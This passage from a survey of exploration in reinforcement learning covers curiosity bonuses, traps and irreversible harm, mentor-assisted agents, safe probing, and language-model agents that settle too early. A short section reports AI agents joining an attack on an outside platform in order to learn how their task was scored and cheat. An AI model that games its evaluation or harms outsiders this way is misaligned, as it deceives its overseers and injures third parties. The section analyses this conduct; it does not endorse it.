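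Avoiding all noise can also be a mistake, because a noisy corridor may lead to a room worth exploring. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) therefore reduces its penalty for noise when the agent is likely to reach something learnable soon afterwards.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's own answer to the noise problem, also from 1991, was to reward improvement instead of error. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed this idea in work on robots. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes it as

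intrinsic reward = log p_new(result) − log p_old(result)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives the observed result before and after learning from it. An agent that knows the coin is fair learns nothing from a toss and earns nothing. If it tries the uncertain option and succeeds, the probability it assigns to success rises from 0.35 to 0.46, for a reward of 0.28. A failure earns 0.09, and the average is 0.16.

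Neural networks don't update so neatly. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, rewarding the agent for the drop in error after one training step led to a final error of 2.94, worse than random wandering. They attribute this to the unreliability of a single measurement. Testing a model on the result it has just learned from can also make noise look learnable. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the coin, the toss gives 1, and the prediction moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 0.55. The squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. Every later toss produces a similar "improvement", although the model never gets better at predicting the coin.

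Two kinds of averaging make the signal more reliable. One is to compare the current model with a slowly updated copy, a method that *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes. The other is learning-progress monitoring, from Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. The agent updates its model at intervals, and a second network learns how large the previous version's errors typically were:

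intrinsic reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Both errors are measured on observations that the model had not yet trained on. For pure noise, the two errors are equal on average, so the bonus averages zero.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added an action that freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions of the state space that each method visited, averaged over five runs.

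| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The noise reduced exploration most for learned features, as one would expect when the agent's own action turns on the noise. It reduced exploration least for learning-progress monitoring, but without noise, disagreement and learned features both explored more than learning-progress monitoring did.

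The pattern was similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. With a wall of flickering pixels, the agent using learning-progress monitoring visited 1,434 positions, more than with any other method tested. It also visited the most, 1,340, when standing still showed it a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from past states did slightly better, with 1,276. In the Atari game Space Invaders, random photographs lowered the score of learning-progress monitoring by 3.9 percent, while the method that had done best on the normal game lost its entire score.

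An agent rewarded for progress may give up on a skill before starting to learn it. If its model takes a thousand attempts to improve at all, those attempts earn no more reward than watching static.

The measure of progress also matters. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the agent counts each result as a fact about the world, a fair die yields ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of information on every throw. By that measure, the coin yields 0.69 nats and the uncertain option 0.65, so the agent prefers the coin again. Counting only information about how the world works avoids this, because another throw of a die known to be fair provides none.

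Viteri and colleagues give an example in which an agent can learn four yes-or-no facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If its reward is the total change in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, the agent chooses to learn only three, because learning all four at once earns 1.875 while learning three in turn earns 1 each time, or 3 in total. An agent rewarded for reducing entropy chooses to learn all four, and in the alarm example it chooses to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, as long as the agent discounts the future or has a fixed horizon.

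### Learnable but useless

Even with a perfect noise filter, an agent can still study things irrelevant to its task. For example, the choice between the safe and uncertain options could include a third that gives no reward but lets the agent read one page of an endless book. Each page is either black or white, with equal probability, and never changes. The error in predicting an unread page is 0.25, all of it reducible. A bonus for disagreement or for error minus noise is therefore about six times as large for a new page as for the uncertain option. Learning progress also favours the book, so an agent that explores only for these bonuses would keep reading forever.

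*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a similar trap, a TV that shows an endless series of new images. Bastankhah and colleagues built a milder one by adding a noiseless third dimension to their maze, which the agent could move along freely but never needed. The agent with random network distillation still visited about 65 percent of the enlarged maze, compared with 40 percent for the agent that pursued the goal.

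A dual controller doesn't need a filter for noise or useless facts, because information is useful to it only for reducing later costs. In the one-equation system from control theory, noise adds the same amount, Q, to the expected cost whatever the input, so the controller gains nothing by seeking it out.

None of the remedies so far restores this link between information and later cost. Learned features, disagreement, noise subtraction and learning progress filter out noise to varying degrees, and random network distillation filters out only noise that repeats. The representations of Mohamed and colleagues discard observations that don't help predict the agent's future, but they don't depend on which futures the task rewards. In all these methods, the task influences the agent only through the separate task reward and the weight β.

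The agent that pursued the goal in Bastankhah and colleagues' maze has a partial link. Its algorithm, called single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, has no separate curiosity bonus. It learns a representation ψ of each state and in effect rewards the agent for reaching states whose representation is similar to the goal's:

implicit reward = ψ(state) · ψ(goal)

At first, almost every state looks similar to the goal. When the agent visits a region and doesn't find the goal there, training lowers that region's similarity to the goal, and the agent moves on. In the noisy maze, where a state includes the value of the random coordinate, it visited only 36 percent of the possible states, while the agent with random network distillation visited 91 percent. But similarity to the goal is only a rough guide to what is worth exploring. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of another room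 the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured through it on its way to the real goal.

*BAMDP Shaping* restores the link fully by changing how the agent receives its bonus. It applies a known technique, potential-based shaping, to agents that plan over their beliefs. Let Φ be the agent's current prediction error, which depends on everything it has seen so far. Instead of receiving Φ at every step, the agent receives the discounted change:

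intrinsic reward = γ × Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

Suppose Φ is 5 in front of the TV and 1 elsewhere, and γ is 0.99. Turning to the TV gives a bonus of 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95. Each further step there gives −0.05, and turning away gives −4.01. An agent that watches forever therefore gets a total discounted bonus of 3.95 − 4.95 = −1. An agent that never looks at the TV gets −0.01 a step, which also adds up to −1 after discounting.

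The same cancellation happens for every policy as long as Φ is bounded, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. In the safe-or-uncertain choice with γ = 0.99, the best plan is still to try the uncertain option until failures lead by two. A well-chosen Φ may help a learning algorithm find that plan sooner, but it can't justify an experiment that the agent's belief and the task reward don't already justify.

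## Exploration that does irreversible harm

In every problem so far, an agent that made a bad choice could choose again. An agent that tried the uncertain option lost a fraction of a point, and one in front of a noisy TV could still turn away. But a robot that tests how fast it can take a bend may crash, and a doctor who tests a dose may kill the patient. Such an experiment can deprive the agent of all the reward it would have received afterwards.

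### Mistakes that can't be undone

An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 by choosing the right actions, so no mistake is permanent. An environment with a trap, a set of states the agent can't leave, isn't ergodic. For example, a wrecked robot is in a trap because no command from its controller can get it working again.

Most regret guarantees assume that there are no traps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0. Whichever action the agent takes first is wrong in one of the two possible environments. Even if it chooses by tossing a coin, its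 expected regret over 1,000 steps is about 500. Better learning doesn't help, because the first action determines all later rewards and the agent observes nothing informative before taking it.

Researchers get round this problem in several ways. Some return the agent to its starting state after each episode, some assume that it can always get from any state to any other, and others judge it only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. Bandit problems avoid the problem automatically, since the same options come back every round. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds may then be a good result, even if it comes from a hundred mistakes that each add 1, but it would mean little if any of those mistakes could have been fatal.

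### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are supposed to succeed in any environment, with or without traps. They measure a policy's value as Leike and Hutter do, so it lies between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program can generate,

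V\*(history) − V(history) → 0 with probability 1

Here V is the agent's own value and V\* is the best value any policy could achieve from the same history. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between them, averaged over time, goes to zero. Thompson sampling meets this weak standard, and so does BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. A related agent, Inq, meets the strong standard.

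The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. Rewards of 1 may keep occurring, but the agent can't reach a point after which its rewards are always near-perfect.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. E is accessible as long as a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of a few steps would cause E with at least some minimum probability. If the agent is only weakly asymptotically optimal, such situations may keep recurring without E happening, but not in a fixed share of all steps.

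If E is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is eventually destroyed or loses every real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world could hardly lose all such opportunities and keep its other abilities. Their example is mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction. The term wouldn't fit a chess program, which never had any way to destroy itself.

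The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose we add a trap to the safe-or-uncertain choice, so that each try of the uncertain option has a 1 percent chance of ending all rewards for good. Suppose also that the agent stops trying that option after its tenth try.

1. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh try, and from then on gives a reward of 1 forever. A program can generate this environment, so the agent has to do well there too.
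2. The agent never makes an eleventh try, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way.
3. In the second environment the best possible value is 1, since heaven is one try away. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays clearly below 1, so the gap never closes.
4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of tries.

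So the tries never end. With a 99 percent chance of surviving each try, the agent survives n tries with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent for a hundred tries and 0.004 percent for a thousand. Cohen and colleagues repeat the argument one step at a time for plans of several steps.

A dogmatic prior stops an agent from exploring by making it expect an imaginary hell if it does. Here the agent must explore because it might find an imaginary heaven. In both cases, nothing the agent has observed is evidence against the imagined outcome.

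### Who needs optimality everywhere?

The second environment in the proof is absurd, so the theorem is only a limited warning about real systems. Nobody needs an agent that would do well in a world where the eleventh jump off a roof led to eternal bliss. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out forever.

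A Bayes-optimal agent also stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example that involves no danger. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 before some unknown date and 1 from that date on. The agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the date never comes, and that if it does come, it is likelier to be early than late. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single try at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if a try at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 99 percent sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries again.

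This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, and neither is AIXI. Cohen and colleagues think their theorem makes it reasonable for such an agent to stop exploring. In the safe-or-uncertain choice with a trap, an agent that knows about the 1 percent risk and has a discount factor of 0.99 shouldn't take the uncertain option even if it knows the option is good, because each try would gain 0.25 and lose about 0.5 in expected future reward.

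The theorem therefore applies only to asymptotically optimal agents, but asymptotic optimality is a surprisingly low standard. V\* is the best value achievable from the present history onwards. In a trap that gives no reward, every policy has a value of 0, so the gap between the agent's value and V\* is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent which goes to Hell on its first step passes this test. Heaven or Hell puts a stricter standard out of reach, that of doing as well as was possible from the start. Past disasters don't count against asymptotic optimality, but an agent still can't achieve it without exploring until it is destroyed or incapacitated.

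The theorem sets no time limit, however, so an agent that runs for only a million steps might finish unharmed. An event can also become inaccessible for a harmless reason, such as a fence along the cliff. Dropping the No Heaven assumption makes less difference than one might hope, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq keep trying everything even where near-perfect rewards are available.

### Hazards that look interesting

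A curiosity bonus can draw an agent towards danger. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) reports that in video games, once an agent with this kind of bonus had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. The researchers nicknamed this behaviour "dancing with skulls". They suggest that dangerous states may be rare in the agent's past experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the bonus for them high.

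This observation was qualitative, so it doesn't show how many more times the agent died than it would have without the bonus. And in a game, death only restarts the episode.

In the choice with a trap, a bonus for information can outweigh a lasting risk. At a belief of 0.2, the first try lowers immediate reward by 0.15 and expected future reward by about 0.5, but yields 0.085 nats of information. If the designer sets the bonus at 10 per nat, the agent receives 0.85 for the try, which exceeds the total loss of about 0.65. Without the bonus, the same agent would refuse even an option it knew to be good.

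Another common way to explore without a task is to reward the agent for spreading its visits evenly over all states. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out that such methods cannot guarantee that the agent stays within safety limits if they don't treat those limits as constraints.

### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can avoid dangerous experiments by leaving them to someone else. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, which is a Bayesian agent like AIXI but sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. Mentee defers when it expects to learn something by watching the mentor, whereas the pessimistic agent described earlier defers when the mentor seems likely to do better.

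The probability that Mentee hands over to the mentor grows with the information it expects to gain from the mentor's next few steps, about both the environment and the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls to zero. Mentee's total information gain can't exceed the entropy of its starting belief, so the probability can't stay above any fixed positive level forever. Once the probability is near zero, Mentee can accurately predict the results of following the mentor's policy, and it departs from that policy only if it expects to do at least as well. In the long run, its value is therefore at least the mentor's, provided its effective horizon is bounded.

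In the original safe-or-uncertain choice, with a discount factor of 0.99, Mentee tries the uncertain option itself, as any Bayes-optimal agent would. Once failures outnumber successes by two, it would normally give up on the option for good, but watching one more try would still yield 0.014 nats of information. If the mentor keeps taking the uncertain option, Mentee keeps learning from the mentor occasionally and returns to the option if it is good.

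The example also shows that Mentee still takes risks of its own. When it isn't asking, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could then lead it into a trap.

The test environment for Mentee was a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, while handing control to the mentor for only about 7 percent of its steps. The comparison didn't include a Bayes-optimal agent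 without a mentor, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the mentor and how much from exploring less.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions, which would interfere less with the agent. But a veto works only if the mentor recognises the danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous series of actions only because it is unfamiliar, without being able to tell that it is dangerous.

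### How often an agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a problem in which survival is the only goal. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a patient's measurements, and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's score is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken over all T steps. The agent never sees these probabilities, since in real life people see only whether a disaster has happened.

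Small errors at each step reduce a product much more than they reduce a sum. An extra risk of 1/√T per step would be acceptable by the usual standard, because it goes to zero as T grows. But over 10,000 steps, that is a 1 percent risk at every step, and the probability of surviving them all is on the order of 10⁻⁴⁴.

The agent may transfer what it learns between similar inputs. If it copies an action that the mentor took on a different input, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.

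Being able to ask a mentor for help isn't enough in general to prevent catastrophe. If the share of steps on which an agent asks goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof spreads the inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and divides this range into sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to infer the correct action in another.

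Suppose there are a million steps, a thousand questions and 30,000 sections, and L is 1. At least 29,000 sections get no question, so the agent can only guess in them. Each wrong guess adds a risk of catastrophe of at most 1/60,000, and half that on average. But the agent guesses wrong about 480,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 percent.

The agent can escape this if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that it can learn. It has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must meet one of two conditions:

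- It has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner.
- It has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. The inputs must also be random enough not to pile up in a small region.

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues keeps a weight on each candidate policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor hasn't shown it for a similar enough input. The random questions make mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar inputs limit the damage each mistake can do. As the number of steps T grows, the total extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero.

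In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to environments where actions have lasting consequences and the agent also has to earn reward. These environments have no resets, may have infinitely many states, and may include states the agent can't leave. Regret now compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret is as large as it can be.

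The proof splits this regret into regret from reaching worse states than the mentor and regret from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. The survival guarantee holds for every payoff function with local generalisation, because the algorithm never observes payoffs. This is enough to keep the states the agent visits close to those the mentor would visit. Regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question again go to zero.

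The agent may have to ask many questions. Ignoring constants, the bound on their number grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a state. For a million steps, the bound is about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

Their guarantee also extends only to matching the mentor's performance. They report that Kosoy (2019) proved a stronger result for environments with finitely many states, where the agent can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

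### Probing with a way back

Without a mentor, an agent can limit itself to experiments it can come back from. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested this in small grid worlds, where the agent explored only if it had a plan for returning. An explorer that greedily pursued unknown squares got stuck. The safe explorer avoided that risk, and after seeing more of the map it found that a move it had ruled out was safe. It did not go east, where the exploration bonuses were much higher, until the strictest safety setting was loosened.

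*ActSafe* (2024) gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain, but restricts it to policies in a safe set.

*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) brings this idea back to dual control. Its system, Dual-gatekeeper, plans an ordinary route and several informative ones that would reveal more about an unknown quantity, such as a drone's air resistance. It pairs each informative route with a backup and checks that both are safe under the remaining uncertainty. The informative route must end where a safe policy can take over, and its predicted extra cost must stay within a fixed limit. Among the routes that pass, the system favours those expected to reduce uncertainty a lot in a short time. If none passes, it takes a backup or continues with the route it had already approved.

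Naveed and colleagues simulated a drone with unknown air resistance on three obstacle courses and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. The table gives the time each method took, in seconds.

| Method | Drone, course 1 | Drone, course 2 | Drone, course 3 | Car, one lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.7 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 244.9 |
| Learning from ordinary movement only | 10.8 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 77.1 |
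| Bonus for information | 14.0 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 77.9 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 10.0 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 76.4 |

Learning made a large difference, but deliberate probing added little. The car that kept its initial uncertainty about grip took more than three times as long as the others to finish its lap. Learning from ordinary driving removed almost all of that extra time, and probing deliberately with Dual-gatekeeper saved less than one more second. The information bonus again did worse than no deliberate probing. With the bonus, the car spent 71 seconds of its lap on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds for Dual-gatekeeper.

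Dual-gatekeeper also never used more than 9 percent of its budget in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about situations in which a useful probe would use a large share of it.

The drone's safety guarantee covers every parameter value and disturbance within known bounds. The car has a statistical guarantee, in which the system simulates each route 1,000 times and accepts it only if the failure probability is very likely below a set tolerance. Naveed and colleagues varied this tolerance on a slippery road. At 5 percent, the system accepted an informative manoeuvre that had failed in 22 of the 1,000 simulations, and at 10 percent it accepted a longer one that had failed in 66. In both cases the car then exceeded its tyre-force limit. At 1 percent, the system rejected both manoeuvres, and the car stayed within its limits for the eight seconds of the test. These are single runs, so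 they don't give failure rates, but the same controller did break a constraint when it had more freedom to probe.

### Knowledge from outside

All of these approaches rely on knowledge that the agent didn't get by trial and error.

| Approach | What it needs in advance | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | A prior that includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and a mentor that explores safely | The agent takes a fatal gamble when it isn't asking |
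| Asking for help in unfamiliar situations | A learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's, a full view of the current state, and a reliable measure of similarity | Two situations look alike but call for different actions |
| Dual-gatekeeper | The form of the equations of motion, bounds on all unknown quantities, a full view of the current state, and a safe policy to fall back on | The equations leave out a hazard |

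Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising a child. For years, parents try to keep the child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the parents stop, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Probing how the score works

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents joined an attack on an outside platform. The most common reason they gave in their reasoning was to learn how their task was scored so that they could cheat, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). It summarises an investigation published that August by METR, which evaluates AI models.

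This is probing in the broad sense, because the agents acted to get information. It also resembles dual control more than curiosity does, since they sought the information to get better results later. But in Feldbaum's problem the cost function is known and the uncertainty is about the system, whereas these agents were uncertain about how their results would be judged and wanted to find out so that they could evade the judgement. The harm also fell on an outsider. A dual controller accounts for damage from probing only if that damage is part of its cost function or breaks one of its constraints, so even perfect dual control would have protected the platform only if the designers had included harm to outsiders in one or the other.

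## Language-model agents that settle too early

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by letting some of this text trigger actions, such as running a command, and adding the results to the model's context. The context is the text the model reads before it writes more.

A language-model agent learns in two separate loops, and it can stop exploring in either. Within a task, its weights (the numbers set by earlier training) stay fixed, and it learns only from its growing context. During training, updates change the weights, so what the agent tries now affects what it will try in later tasks.

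### Suffix failures

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, described bandit problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, the agent chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button paid off 60 percent of the time and each of the others 40 percent.

In so few rounds, luck hides much of the difference in reward between good and bad strategies, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted suffix failures. A game has a suffix failure at round t if the agent never presses the best button in round t or later. In five out of ten games, GPT-4 with a basic prompt never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. A greedy algorithm failed this way in 48 percent of games and Thompson sampling in 1 percent. GPT-4 still had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling, because in some games it happened to settle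 on the best button early. In 20 games of 500 rounds each, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60 percent and earned much less than the standard algorithms.

Better prompts helped only in combination. A hint to explore, a request for written reasoning, and a summary of each button's average reward each left the failure rate at 50 percent or more when used alone. With all three, plus a reminder to reason, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in ten games and a rate of 3 percent in 40 games of 200 rounds. Without the summary, the rate in these longer games was 12 percent. No other combination of model and prompt explored satisfactorily. A few avoided suffix failures only by spreading their choices almost evenly until the end.

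A suffix failure isn't always a mistake. In the safe-or-uncertain choice, a Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up on a good option in one case out of nine. A suffix failure also doesn't prove that the agent is greedy. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the button with the best average in only 52 percent of rounds, so something else must have influenced its choices.

### Greedy choices and repeated ones

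Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for causes of settling early in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Given ten options and 50 rounds, and with written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40 percent of the options on average and the larger two tried 65 percent. The models did almost all of their exploring in the first ten rounds, then favoured the best option they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the options.

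The smallest model also had a frequency bias, meaning it tended to repeat the most common action in its context even if that action gave little reward. Schmied and colleagues showed this with artificial histories that repeated one action up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time and the largest only 14 percent, though the largest was greedy instead. The researchers attribute the bias to pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text. The bias can lock an agent into one action even if the agent never estimates rewards, because each repetition makes the next one more likely.

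Knowing how to explore wasn't enough either. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every option's score and then choose. It identified the highest-scoring option in 87 percent of cases, but picked that option much less often (21 percent) than the best one it had already tried (58 percent). When they made the agent try every option once at the start, it nearly matched UCB, so it could use good data that it didn't collect by itself.

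### Training that lowers regret and adds suffix failures

Training language models on bandit games changes how much they explore, but doesn't always increase it. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model by reinforcement learning, and the share of options it tried rose by 12 percentage points. A bonus for untried options raised the share further, from about 50 to 70 percent.

Chen, Chen and colleagues got a less reassuring result in *When Greedy Wins* (2025). They trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on games with five options and 50 rounds, then tested them on 64 games of 300 rounds. The first version learned by reinforcement learning from the game's rewards, the second got a reward whenever it made the same choice as UCB, and the third learned from worked examples of UCB's calculations.

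| Agent | Average reward per round | Share of rounds on the best option | Games without the best option from round 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on game rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

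All three kinds of training raised reward, and all three introduced suffix failures that the original model didn't have. The difference between UCB and the model rewarded for copying it is only three games against six, which could be chance. The model's written reasoning is stronger evidence that it had learned a greedier rule. If n is the number of times the agent has tried an option and t is the current round, UCB adds this bonus to the option's average reward:

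C√(log t / n)

The bonus grows as time passes, so UCB eventually returns to every option. In 98 percent of its explanations, the trained model used a different formula:

C√(log(n + 1) / n)

This bonus depends only on n, which stops changing once the agent abandons the option. With C = 0.5 and an option tried twice, UCB's bonus rises from 0.70 in round 50 to 0.84 in round 300, while the model's stays at 0.37. In the theory of greedy crowds, this kind of fixed optimism makes lock-in rarer but doesn't prevent it.

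Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the teacher. Late in a game, UCB nearly always chooses the option with the best average, so a student can earn most of the reward for imitation by being greedy. The short training games probably contributed too, because information is less useful in a game of 50 rounds than in one of 300.

The two studies are compatible. Before training, the small Gemma model tried too few options, while the Qwen model was too undecided, choosing the option with the best average in only about half of the first 50 rounds. Training moved both towards strategies that earn more reward over 50 rounds.

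### Choosing between two peers

An agent that delegates work to other agents faces a similar bandit problem. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60 and 50 percent of the time. Before each choice, the prompt included both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve more. Over 30 runs of 50 questions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to send nearly all the questions to one peer, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two.

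These results show that the agents committed early, but not that this hurt their performance. After 25 questions to each peer, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of 0.14, larger than the true difference of 0.10. Even a careful agent would often pick the worse peer, and always using that peer would result in only five fewer correct answers on average.

In a more informative second test, the peers had success rates of 60 and 40 percent. Qwen2.5-7B chose the worse peer for most of the last ten questions in half of its runs, no better than if it had picked a peer at random at the start and never switched. With the UCB formula in its prompt, this happened in 23 percent of runs. When a calculator worked out the UCB scores, it never happened, and the model did almost exactly as well as UCB. Evidently the model would follow an exploration rule but couldn't apply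 it reliably by itself.

A language model also starts with associations that a standard bandit algorithm lacks. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the meanings of words bias how language models explore. In the choice between a safe option and an uncertain one, the options' names might sway such an agent before it has seen any results.

Newer models still seem to lose more by exploring badly than by misreading their results. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents took noisy measurements and then made a final pick. Four models' picks fell about 1.1 points short of the best possible value of about 8.8. Poor exploration accounted for 65 percent of this gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85 to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and their prompt didn't mention measurement error, so the result is weak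 evidence about how GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) explores when it reasons at length.

### Solutions found and ignored

An agent can also settle on a plan and ignore information it already has. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three sets of test tasks and checked whether agents found and used them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution file in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 percent. In AppWorld, which has everyday tasks such as managing email, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5 percent of runs and used it in 0.5 percent.

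Inattention probably explains at least part of the result. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solutions in 37 percent of runs instead of 11 percent. The prompt that told agents to investigate every file they found worked best both with planted solutions and on the original tasks, which had none. An agent might also have a good reason to ignore a ready-made answer, for example if it suspects cheating or a trap.

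Giving agents a special tool for editing files raised their success rate but made them less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the tool triggers a familiar routine, so the agent starts editing before it has explored its environment.

This failure resembles that of the risk-averse learner in the Guarded Maze, which discarded its successful episodes. It isn't lock-in, because the language-model agent already has the information it needs.

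### Exploring before the task begins

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from success. They put agents in three text-based worlds, involving household chores, science experiments and crafting, with up to 100 steps and no task except to explore. For each world, they had a list of places, objects and other facts that a good explorer should discover. Coverage is the share of that list an agent found. They then gave each agent's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks with and without them.

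| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in task success with its notes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on task rewards | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training only on task rewards reduced coverage, and notes from shallow exploration did more harm than good. Claude Opus 4.5's result is a clear counterexample to the idea that language models in general can't explore. But the model was told to explore, so the result doesn't show whether it would choose to do so in the middle of a task.

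In Ye and colleagues' explore-then-act method, the agent explores for a fixed number of steps, summarises what it has learned, and only then receives its task. They trained Qwen3-4B with one run that rewarded coverage for every five that rewarded task success. Without an exploration phase, this model's success rate was 77.2 percent, compared with 73.9 percent after task training alone. Adding an exploration phase raised its rate to 79.5 percent, but made almost no difference to the model trained only on tasks. The extra training also cut the share of repeated actions in failed runs from 63 to 25 percent.

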